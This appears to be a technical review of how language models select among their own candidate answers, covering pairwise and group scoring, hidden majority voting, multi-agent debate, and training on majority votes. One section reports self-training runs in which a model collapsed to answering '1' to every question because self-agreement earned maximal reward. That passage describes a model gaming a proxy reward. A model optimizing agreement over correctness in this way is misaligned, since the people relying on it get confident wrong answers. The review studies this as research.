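In pointwise scoring, each call contains the problem and one candidate. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to trace the candidate program on test cases without running it, write out its reasoning, and end with a rating from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust). The method returns the highest-rated candidate.

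Pairwise scoring puts two candidates in the same call. The model rates each from 1 to 10, and the candidate with the higher rating wins the comparison. Group scoring puts more candidates in the call, usually four, and the model compares them all before rating each one.

In pointwise scoring, a model rates each candidate alone on an absolute scale, and it often gives nearly all of them high ratings. On one problem about assigning elements to groups, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs a 10, although only four were correct. Pointwise scoring selected a program that passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs. In pairwise scoring, the model identified another program's algorithm as faster, and that program was correct.

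### A tournament of pairs

With 16 candidates there are 120 possible pairs, so Singh and colleagues use a tournament that needs at most 48 comparisons. It starts with random pairs and continues until each candidate has met at least two opponents. The program then sorts the candidates by their scores so far and pairs neighbours, as a chess tournament matches players with similar records. A candidate's score is its share of wins, with decisive results counting more:

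$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\max\!\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\;0.1\right)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A candidate that beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7 scores 6/7, or 0.86, because the win has six times the weight of the loss.

Comparing the tournament winner with a single sample gives the clearest evidence of judgment. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, a single program by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was correct 40.2% of the time, while the tournament winner among 16 programs was correct 63.9% of the time. The gain was 15.4 points on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, a single program was already correct 99.3% of the time.

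Singh and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite. The model wrote eight patches per issue, then judged them using only the issue description and the changed lines. The first patch resolved 79 issues. The patch the model rated highest when scoring patches one at a time resolved 85, and the winner of a tournament in which it compared patches with each other resolved 100. Because the first patch is equivalent to a random pick, selection by tournament resolved 21 more issues than selection by chance.

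In one of these issues, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure with a draggable legend. The patch that won the tournament fixed code that legends and annotations share, while the patch with the best pointwise rating changed only the legend code and didn't resolve the issue. For an error in the web framework Django, however, the tournament chose an elaborate two-file patch that failed, while pointwise scoring chose a short one that worked.

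Pairwise scoring also beat pointwise scoring on the other sets. On 165 problems from CodeContests, it raised GPT-OSS-20B from 109 correct to 121 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 65 to 76. On an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, the gains were 8.6 and 4.3 points. On 30 contest problems from HMMT, the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 points, or only three and two problems.

Pointwise scoring was at a disadvantage in these tests because it rated each candidate only once. A pairwise tournament of 48 comparisons rates each of 16 candidates six times on average, which reduces noise and breaks ties. In the five SWE-bench examples that Singh and colleagues print, the pointwise rankings list most patches in the order the model wrote them, which would happen if many tied and the program broke ties by position. With 64 model calls for each method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 45% on the programming sets with pairwise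 scoring and about 33% with pointwise scoring. But the pointwise version used its calls on 32 candidates with one rating each, rather than on more ratings of the same 16.

A separate part of the work trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time. The training used 24,000 programming problems and rewarded verdicts that matched the test results. With 16 candidates, this model reached 53.9% on the earlier LiveCodeBench set, against 47.4% for a model trained the same way to rate programs one at a time. Both are trained verifiers, so the 6.5-point difference doesn't measure how well the original model could judge programs without that training.

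### Random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues gave pointwise scoring a fairer test by repeating it and averaging the ratings. GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B each wrote 128 candidates per question for the February 2025 HMMT contest, LiveCodeBench v6 and 100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a generator of reasoning tasks. They compared repeated pointwise scoring, Singh and colleagues' tournament and a new method called SCORPIO.

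SCORPIO shuffles the 128 candidates, divides them into 32 groups of four and has the model rate each group in one call. It then reshuffles them and repeats the process, so each candidate is rated alongside different ones in each round. A candidate's score is the average of its ratings.

On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the better of the other two methods. It also matched that method's best result at 17% to 41% lower cost, counting both writing and judging. On programming, all three methods peaked at about the same accuracy. Much of pairwise scoring's advantage over pointwise scoring on code may therefore come from the additional ratings.

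The two studies also disagree about whether a tournament needs carefully chosen pairs. Singh and colleagues report 76.3% on LiveCodeBench v6 with their pairing rule and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave a similar or lower rate of ranking mistakes once the model had made enough comparisons. Because the gap in the first study is so small, the choice of pairs probably matters much less than showing the model candidates together and having it rate them often.

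### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage across the three question sets and two models. To find out why more scoring did not close the gap, Buvanesh and colleagues measured ranking error, the share of correct-incorrect solution pairs in which the model ranks the incorrect solution above or level with the correct one.

Let p be the chance that a full round of scoring ranks a particular pair wrongly. Then

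$$p=\underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance is high when the order of the pair changes from one scoring to the next. The squared bias is high when the judge repeats the same mistake. Two judges with the same ranking error can divide it very differently:

| Judge | Ranking error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misranks every pair 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
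| Always misranks 30% of pairs, never the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Repetition helps only the inconsistent judge in the top row. If its ratings vary independently around a fixed average and follow a bell curve, averaging 20 rounds cuts its error on each pair from 30% to about 1%. Both parts of the error shrink, which is why measured bias falls at first. But if a judge misranks a pair 70% of the time, averaging raises that to about 99%. Averaging ratings therefore affects a pair in the same way that adding samples affects a majority vote.

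Between 10 and 20 rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. With unlimited rounds, this share would reach a projected 91% to 99%, based on extending the variance curve.

Part of this bias may come from tied scores rather than a preference for wrong solutions. If a correct and an incorrect solution both receive a 10 in every round, the tie counts as a misranking with probability 1, although a random choice between them would be right half the time.

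Groups of eight had more bias on code than smaller groups, perhaps because the model had too much to compare. A stronger judge improved selection considerably. When Qwen3.5-4B scored its own candidates, the chosen one was right on 67.6% of the HMMT problems and 57.0% of the programming problems. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the same candidates, these figures rose to 75.0% and 71.6%. The pools therefore contained correct programs that Qwen3.5-4B failed to select, although GPT-OSS-20B may simply be better at solving the problems.

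More capable models also fall short of coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged summaries of its own eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage, and more scoring again did not remove the bias in its judgments.

### Where a majority vote would stand

Buvanesh and colleagues compare SCORPIO with other scoring methods but not with majority voting, although a program could count matching answers to the mathematics problems and many of the puzzles. A gain over pointwise scoring therefore does not show that SCORPIO beats majority voting.

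Venkatraman and colleagues made that comparison for a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same 100 puzzles and on similar sets of mathematics and programming problems. The model wrote 160 solutions per question and accepted or rejected each one. The self-verification column gives the average score of the accepted solutions, which is the expected score of one picked at random.

| Question set | Single sample | Self-verification | Majority vote |
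|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 48.2 | 68.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 32.8 | 35.0 |
| Reasoning Gym games | 53.9 | 56.4 | 65.2 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 49.6 | 50.9 | – |

Majority voting did best wherever answers could be counted. On the puzzles, it gained 11.3 points over a single sample, while self-verification gained 2.5. These results don't settle whether voting would also beat SCORPIO on the puzzles. SCORPIO rates each solution repeatedly, which is a much finer test than self-verification's accept-or-reject decision, but its lead of 2 to 7 points over other scoring methods is smaller than voting's lead over self-verification.

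On programming, self-verification gained only 1.3 points over a single sample. Voting cannot explain this gain, and the model saw one program at a time, so it could not have noticed agreement between programs. The gain is therefore direct evidence of judgment. The much larger gains from comparing programs are harder to interpret, because the model sees more than one program and could notice where they agree.

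### How a verdict can conceal a vote

A judge that sees four solutions with the answers 12, 12, 12 and 15 can rate the three matching ones highly without checking any of them. Over many random groups, these ratings reproduce a majority vote over the whole pool, even though the judge never sees more than four solutions at once.

Suppose the judge rates each solution by the number of companions in its group that share its answer. If $n_a$ of the N solutions in the pool give answer a, the average rating of each of them approaches

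$$3\cdot\frac{n_a-1}{N-1}$$

With this judge, the most common answer always gets the highest average score. In one of the pools from Buvanesh and colleagues, 67 of 128 solutions gave the same wrong answer and 45 gave the correct one. The judge would give those 67 solutions an average of 1.56 and the correct ones 1.04, so the program would return the wrong answer.

SCORPIO's prompts make it easy for the model to use agreement between solutions when scoring them. They instruct the model to start by comparing and contrasting the solutions and, for mathematics and puzzles, to grade only the final answer. A separate prompt for unfinished solutions includes the sentence "Where the candidates agree or diverge is itself evidence about what is right." SCORPIO had a lead on mathematics and puzzles, where matching answers are easy to see, but not on code, where they are harder to see. Reliance on agreement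 would explain this pattern, but it could also arise because long programs are harder to compare in any respect.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses, usually eight, into one prompt and explicitly asked the model to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with this method, 90.4% with an ordinary majority vote and 82.9% with a random pick.

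The method also worked on code. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote database queries for the BIRD-SQL benchmark and Python data analysis programs for the ARCADE benchmark. For comparison, Chen and colleagues took a vote by running the candidates and returning one that produced the most common result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Choice among eight candidates | BIRD-SQL | ARCADE |
|---|---|---|
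| Random pick | 41.9 | 26.8 |
| Most consistent, according to the model | 45.5 | 30.1 |
| Most common result when run | 45.6 | 30.3 |
| Perfect selection | 53.3 | 40.5 |

A model looking for consensus among programs can therefore gain almost as much as a vote, without running them. This weakens the argument that a gain on code must come from judging correctness. However, both consensus methods first discarded programs with invalid syntax. If the random pick included those programs, the filter accounts for some of the gain. The model may also have looked for correct programs despite the instruction to look for consensus, and the totals don't show whether it chose the same programs as the vote.

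On mathematics, Chen and colleagues did check how often the model's choice matched the majority vote. It matched the vote more often than it was correct, and many of the mismatches came from ties. With 16 responses instead of eight, the choice matched the vote less often and accuracy on GSM8K fell, which they attribute partly to the model's imperfect counting.

It is less certain how well a model detects consensus among programs. In an example from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compared responses to a GSM8K problem step by step, but named the most consistent of several programs without comparing them that way.

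A weak judge can also use consensus to choose among a stronger model's answers. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, had Llama-3.1-8B pick the most consistent of five responses on seven sets of questions. This raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 48.4% when Llama chose among its own responses, and from 68.4% to 69.4% when it chose among those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

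### Telling judgment from agreement

When a judge compares only two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, it has no majority to follow, so a judge that relies only on agreement is right half the time. Kwok and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on such pairs from Terminal-Bench, and it preferred the successful attempt in up to 78.3% of them. The attempts came from other models, so measuring self-judgment would require repeating the test with a model judging its own attempts.

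Singh and colleagues' tournament has much of the same protection. The model sees two programs at a time, and two equal ratings count as a tie, so programs that agree don't raise each other's share of wins. Its gains over a single sample are therefore better evidence of judgment than gains from groups of four. In one pool of 16 programs by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, only one was correct, and it won all its comparisons. Pointwise scoring had given it an 8 and a wrong program a 10.

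Scoring candidates in pairs does not remove every influence of frequency, because a judge that checks by solving the problem again will still favour the model's most common answer. Testing only on questions where that answer is wrong would deal with this.

The pool with 67 identical wrong answers is such a question. Three positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

$$x^{\log_2(yz)}=2^8\cdot3^4,\quad y^{\log_2(zx)}=2^9\cdot3^6,\quad z^{\log_2(xy)}=2^5\cdot3^{10}$$

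and the task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns each left-hand side into a product, such as $\log_2 x\,(\log_2 y+\log_2 z)$. Reversing the signs of all three logarithms leaves these products unchanged but turns xyz into its reciprocal. The possible values are therefore 576 and 1/576, and the majority overlooked the smaller one.

Buvanesh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B gave one solution with the wrong answer, 576, a high rating on its own but a low rating in most random groups of four. Agreement among the solutions cannot explain the low ratings, because given the make-up of the pool, the correct answer, 1/576, would outnumber 576 in only 9% of such groups and tie with it in another 21%. In one group, three solutions answered 576 and one answered 1/576. The model checked the negative logarithms, then gave each of the three a 1 and the correct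 solution a 10. This shows that the model can reject the majority answer when it compares solutions, but the researchers chose this single problem to illustrate the benefit of comparison, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

This example could become a general test if the pool held equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. For this problem, a researcher could discard 22 of the 67 wrong solutions at random, leaving 45 correct and 45 wrong, and put two of each in every group. A judge that only counts matching solutions would then have no preference, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the content of the solutions. Using groups with three correct solutions and one wrong, and the reverse, would show how much agreement changes the ratings of the same solution.

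For code, a researcher could run the candidates on the same inputs after the judge has chosen, and cluster those that return the same results. If the judge nearly always picks from the largest cluster, its verdicts add little to an execution-based vote. Its choices outside that cluster would show whether it can recognise a correct program when most of the others return different results.

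## Debate between copies of a model

A model that reads several candidate answers at once can judge them on their merits or follow the majority. The same is true in multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model, called agents, read and respond to one another's answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*.

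Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later round, it receives its own last response and those of other agents, with instructions to use them as advice when revising its answer. After the last round, a majority vote over the agents' answers determines the final answer.

The agents' first answers are ordinary repeated samples, so a program can compare a vote taken before any discussion with the vote at the end. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, a model works only on its own answer, whereas an agent in a debate sees competing solutions and has to judge which is correct. If the final vote is more accurate than the first, that judgment is a likely reason. But revising also gives each agent more attempts at the problem, which could help even without any judgment.

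Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared debate with a majority vote over the same number of responses. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine responses, so the matching vote uses nine samples. Debate did slightly better than a vote over three samples but clearly worse than a vote over nine. Huang and colleagues concluded that the improvement over a single answer came from self-consistency rather than self-correction.

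### What discussion adds to the first vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this on seven benchmarks. Five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B debated each question for two, three or five rounds. Two of the benchmarks covered everyday reasoning, and the others covered arithmetic, math word problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, and judging which of two texts was more helpful or harmless.

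On average, voting on the first answers raised Qwen's accuracy from 72.05% for one agent to 76.91%, and Llama's from 62.03% to 72.42%. The table shows how much debate then changed accuracy, in percentage points relative to the first vote.

| Form of debate | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 rounds | Qwen, 5 rounds | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 3 rounds | Llama, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reads all the others | −3.1 | −5.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.8 |
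| Each agent reads only some others | −3.6 | −4.7 | −5.3 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
| A central agent combines the answers | −11.4 | −10.8 | −10.2 | −11.5 | −11.9 | −15.7 |

All 18 debate averages are below the average for the first vote. That vote scored 4.9 points above a single Qwen agent and 10.4 above a single Llama agent. Two rounds of debate in which each agent read every other agent's responses scored only 1.7 and 7.3 points above the single agents, with three times as many responses as the vote. Debate can therefore look useful when it is compared only with a single agent.

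Most of Qwen's loss comes from calculation. On 100 arithmetic questions, its first vote was right on 99%, but the vote after two rounds of full debate was right on 76%, and the vote after three rounds on 67%. On the five sets without arithmetic or word problems, Qwen's vote was on average 1.3 points better than its first vote after two rounds and half a point worse after five. Llama's vote on the same five sets was 1.4 points worse than its first vote after two rounds.

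Whether debate or majority voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answer. With an answer extractor from earlier debate research, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K after debate and 67.0% with majority voting. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the gains that earlier studies reported for debate may therefore come from programs misreading correct answers.

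Results were similar with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, majority voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. Debate among three GPT-4 agents scored between 1.5 points below the vote and 0.7 points above it, depending on the benchmark and the number of rounds.

### Why discussion can be neutral

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why debate might not help. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. If the weights add up to A, and the correct answer's share of them is p, the agent gives the correct answer with probability p. The agent then reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of each answer every time it appears. If c of the n answers are correct, the new belief in the correct answer is

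$$p'=\frac{Ap+c}{A+n}$$

When all the agents are identical copies and everyone reads everyone, each answer is correct with probability p. The expected value of c is therefore np, and

$$\mathbb E[p']=\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p$$

During a debate, the belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may strengthen or weaken this belief, but these changes cancel out on average, so debate changes where errors occur without making them less frequent.

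Suppose five agents start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the first answers are correct, everyone's belief in the correct answer rises to 70%. If only two are correct, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible first answers, it stays at 60%.

The vote nevertheless gets worse in this example, from 68.3% correct on the first answers to 66.7% after one round of discussion. Before the discussion, the agents' errors are independent, which helps the vote. Afterwards, all five agents have read the same answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them at once. Discussion beats the first vote only if it improves the agents' accuracy enough to make up for the lost independence.

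Qwen's agents matched the theory only on the five sets without calculation, where their average accuracy was 67.2% for single answers and 67.4% after the first exchange. On arithmetic, it fell from 81.4% to 54.0%, and on GSM8K from 87.1% to 77.4%. Choi and colleagues describe accuracy over the rounds as essentially flat, but their curves start after the first exchange and so leave out these drops. On the calculation sets, reading other answers seems to have lowered accuracy, whereas the theory predicts no change on average.

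### What changes if agents recognise a good argument

The proof assumes that an agent gives every answer it reads equal weight, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Since the proof assumes that agents do not judge reasoning, it cannot show that models are unable to. If agents find correct arguments more convincing than wrong ones, a correct answer should add more weight than a wrong one, and the expected belief in the correct answer can rise. The proof also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads, which is not the case when some agents know more than others.

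Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out how good the judgment has to be. Suppose that p is an agent's belief after counting the answers, and that examining the arguments adds weight $w_C$ to the correct answer and $w_W$ to the wrong ones. The belief in the correct answer rises only if

$$\frac{w_C}{w_C+w_W}>p$$

An agent that believes the correct answer with 60% probability must give it more than 60% of the new weight to become more confident in it. Spreading the weight in proportion to each answer's popularity leaves the agent's belief unchanged.

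Confidence could have the same effect. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer rises on average during debate if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be correct. Greater diversity among the first answers raises only the starting probability, and the discussion that follows doesn't move the belief up or down on average.

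To see how much recognition could add, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds of full debate, Qwen's average reached 82.9%, six points above the first vote. This overstates the gain from recognition, because the rule also preserves lucky guesses. Without the key, they had agents either keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority or adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, these rules scored 75.2% and 75.8%, much better than ordinary debate but still below the majority vote.

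### A proof in favour of debate

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different model of debate. In this model, agents try to infer the right way to understand a question from the responses they read. A response counts as evidence for an interpretation if it is more likely under that interpretation than under others. The model therefore includes some judgment, because agents weigh what a response contains.

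Under the theorem, debate beats the first vote when five conditions hold. The right interpretation must fit the question best and must make a correct answer more likely than any wrong interpretation does. No agent may rule out the right interpretation in advance. Responses must be independent once the interpretation is fixed, and at least one first response must fit the right interpretation better than it fits any other.

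These conditions do not guarantee the result. Suppose one response is twice as likely under the right interpretation as under a particular wrong one, and six others are twice as likely under the wrong one. Together, the seven responses favour the wrong interpretation by 32 to 1, even though one of them is good.

A later step omits the advantage of voting. The proof bounds the accuracy of the first vote by

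$$P(\text{first vote correct})\le \text{average accuracy of one agent}+\varepsilon_0$$

and treats $\varepsilon_0$ as a minor discrepancy that disappears with many agents. But $\varepsilon_0$ has to be at least as large as the gain from voting, which was 10.4 points for Llama in Choi and colleagues' experiment. If independent agents are each right 60% of the time on questions with two options, a large vote is right almost always, and $\varepsilon_0$ grows towards 40 points. Even if every round made the agents more accurate, the argument would show only that debate beats a typical single agent.

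The experiments favour debate more than the proof does. Hu and colleagues mostly used judging tasks, such as deciding which of two responses is better, with seven agents and up to ten rounds. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate beat majority voting in 15, lost in six and tied in one, with an average lead of 0.3 points. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate was ahead on all six benchmarks, by an average of 2.1 points. However, a debate could use up to 77 responses, compared with seven for the vote.

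Another test on judging tasks, *SLMJury* (2026), found no such benefit. The best vote among three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Every debate scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member. The debates mixed models of different ability, so part of the loss may come from weaker judges persuading stronger ones.

### Recent comparisons with the vote

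Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories describe different situations. In their view, discussion neither helps nor hurts when the agents are similar, but it helps when one agent has an informative response that the others lack. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on three sets of mathematics problems, comparing a vote over seven samples with a two-round debate among three agents. Debate did worse than voting in four of the six comparisons, tied in one and did better in one, while using more than twice as many tokens.

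Debate's only lead over the vote was on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with the vote. With the vote, the same model scored only 73.8% on MATH-500, which also includes easier problems, so the grading may have been unreliable. Yoa and colleagues got better results by consulting another agent only when the first one's token probabilities indicated uncertainty. On MATH-500, Gemini reached 87.2% this way, solving four more problems than it did with the vote and using about a fifth of the tokens.

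Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report the best recent results for debate, comparing four debating agents with a vote over 20 samples. Averaged over eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B scored 74.8% after three rounds of debate, against 71.6% for the vote. OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 60.1% against 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from a set of 60 questions on moral disputes, where debate got 12 more right than the vote. Without that set, the average lead with Qwen was 0.8 points. With both models, debate scored lower than the vote on MATH-500 and higher on GPQA's science questions.

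They also write debate's gain over the first vote as two kinds of rescue minus the regressions:

$$\text{gain}=H R+M I-V L$$

V is the share of questions that the vote gets right, H the share where the vote is wrong but some agent's first answer is right, and M the share where no first answer is right. Debate corrects a fraction R of the H questions and a fraction I of the M questions, but makes the answer wrong on a fraction L of the V questions. Only the corrections to H questions can come from recognising an existing correct answer. For OLMo on MATH-500, H was between 3.3% and 6.3% of all questions, but debate still lowered accuracy in all four groups of agents.

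In another check, a judging step on the agents' first answers raised average accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%. The same step after three rounds of discussion gave 78.5%, so discussion added about two percentage points. Some of these groups consisted of copies with slightly altered weights, which makes their first answers more varied than those of exact copies.

### Revising alone and revising after reading others

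Comparing debate with isolated revision, in which agents revise their answers without seeing any others, can show the effect of reading other answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Accuracy was 73.0% before any revision, 72.0% after three rounds of debate, and 73.6% after isolated revision. Debate also lowered coverage from 75% to 73%, because some agents abandoned correct answers that no other agent had. Isolated revision left coverage unchanged and used 12,461 tokens per question, compared with 22,346 for debate.

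The reasoning model changed its answer in 2.2% to 6.1% of cases, while models of similar size without reasoning did so in 42% to 90%. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found similar stability on opinion questions, where two copies of one model switched options in 4.1% of turns. If agents rarely change their answers, the final vote can differ little from the first. But opinion questions have no correct answer, so Qian's result does not show whether the switches were improvements.

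### Whether correct arguments persuade more than wrong ones

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how agents respond to arguments. They chose debates that began with both correct and incorrect answers, then changed only what one agent read. After reading three short messages supporting the correct answer, agents were right 65.5% of the time on average, compared with 32.5% after neutral text.

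They also removed the stated answers from pairs of correct and wrong arguments of equal length. With both models, and on both science and general-knowledge questions, the agent favoured the correct answer more after seeing the correct argument than after seeing the wrong one. The effect therefore does not depend on seeing an answer repeated.

However, an agent that believed every argument it read would produce both results, because correct arguments would lead it to the correct answer and wrong arguments would lead it away. An agent with judgment must move further from its neutral position when it reads a correct argument than when it reads an equally long wrong one. An exchange between equal numbers of right and wrong agents would tend to favour the right answer only if the agents responded in this way.

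## Training a model on its own majority answers

Debate changes only what a model reads, but a majority vote can also be used to train the model, by treating the majority answer as correct and rewarding outputs that match it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and described the training signal as the model's own judgment. If that description is right, a gain from voting is itself evidence that a model recognises better answers than it typically gives.

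### Rewarding agreement

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics, an output usually scores 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Shafayat and colleagues replaced the key with a vote. At each step, the model answers 16 questions 32 times each. If $\hat a$ is the most frequent answer to a question, the output $y_i$ with final answer $a_i$ gets the reward

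$$r(y_i)=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

The program compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other 31 outputs for the same question. Suppose 20 of the 32 outputs share the leading answer. Each of those 20 gets a reward 0.39 above the average of the others (1 − 19/31), and each of the remaining 12 gets a reward 0.65 below the average of the others (0 − 20/31). The update therefore makes the leading answer more common. The next vote on that question uses the updated model's answers.

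Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The researchers trained it separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a contest-training website. They tested it on three other sets of contest problems.

At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's single-sample accuracy, whichever set it trained on. With MATH and the past AIME problems, the result matched training on true answers to within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the two methods gave similar accuracy at first, but accuracy from training on majority answers peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, and after 1,200 steps the model answered every question with 1 and a few incoherent words.

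The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. A model that answers 1 to every question always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward of 1, while a model whose majority answer is always correct gets only 0.8 if it gives that answer 80% of the time.

Training on MATH also led to collapse when it went beyond two passes through the problems. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that harder questions cause collapse sooner because learning to answer them consistently is easier than learning to solve them. Training only on the third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers were most consistent prevented collapse for three full passes, and worked about as well as training on true answers to the whole set.

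Other models have done worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority rewards harmed the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, while the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting they tried with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Even the most stable setting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In 600-step runs, training collapsed on sets of 512 or more questions but not on sets of up to 128.

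### Two definitions of the gap

Shafayat and colleagues define a generation–verification gap by the accuracy of a selector f that picks one output from n. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, the gap is positive when

$$P\big(f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)=y^*\big)>P(y=y^*)$$

The selector can be any rule, including the majority vote. A positive gap has also been interpreted as greater skill at recognising correct solutions than at producing them. In *DiSCTT*, Moradi and Mudur (2026) similarly call a match with the majority answer a "correctness indicator".

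The notion originally rested on a model's scores of its own outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Mind the Gap* for a generator f and a verifier g, which are the same model in self-improvement. Let $\hat u_g(x,y)$ be the verifier's score for output y, w a function that turns scores into weights, and J the average accuracy. Then

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f),\qquad f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big)$$

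Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and filtering by its own scores keeps 90% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. Half of the kept outputs are correct, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's is 10 points. If the filter keeps 60% of both, the gap is zero.

This formula allows voting, since a program could score each output by how often the model gives the same answer. But Song and colleagues describe verification as prompting a model to assess a response, which excludes voting. All the scoring methods they tested use such prompting.

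Under this definition, a model can do well on a task and still have no gap. Qwen-2-72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but filtering its answers by its own scores changed its accuracy by less than one point. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model got only 8.8% right, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing on sudoku, although checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in.

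Davidson and colleagues observe that researchers use the term for different phenomena without a shared vocabulary. One of their own measures subtracts the accuracy of a model's answers from the accuracy of its verdicts on those answers. This gap can be large even when the model shows no judgment. For example, a model that answers 10% of questions correctly and rejects every answer has 90% accurate verdicts, and so a gap of 80 points, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

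### The case for counting a vote

A set of samples contains information that a single sample lacks, and training a model on its majority answers can incorporate that information into its individual outputs. This counts as self-improvement under the broad definition, even if the model never inspects an answer.

Training a model on its majority answers can also correct some that were wrong before training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base once on majority answers and once on true ones. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on majority answers, the model's majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples alone would have changed.

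Their explanation is that every question in a batch changes the same parameters. Wrong votes push the model in directions specific to each question, so they largely cancel out, while correct votes share a direction. Random errors show how this works. If a program flips each true reward r with probability ε, the expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon(1-r)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)r$$

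Flipping a 0-or-1 reward r with probability ε changes its expected value to (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the average reward for the question removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size. With 30% of rewards flipped, it is 40% as large.

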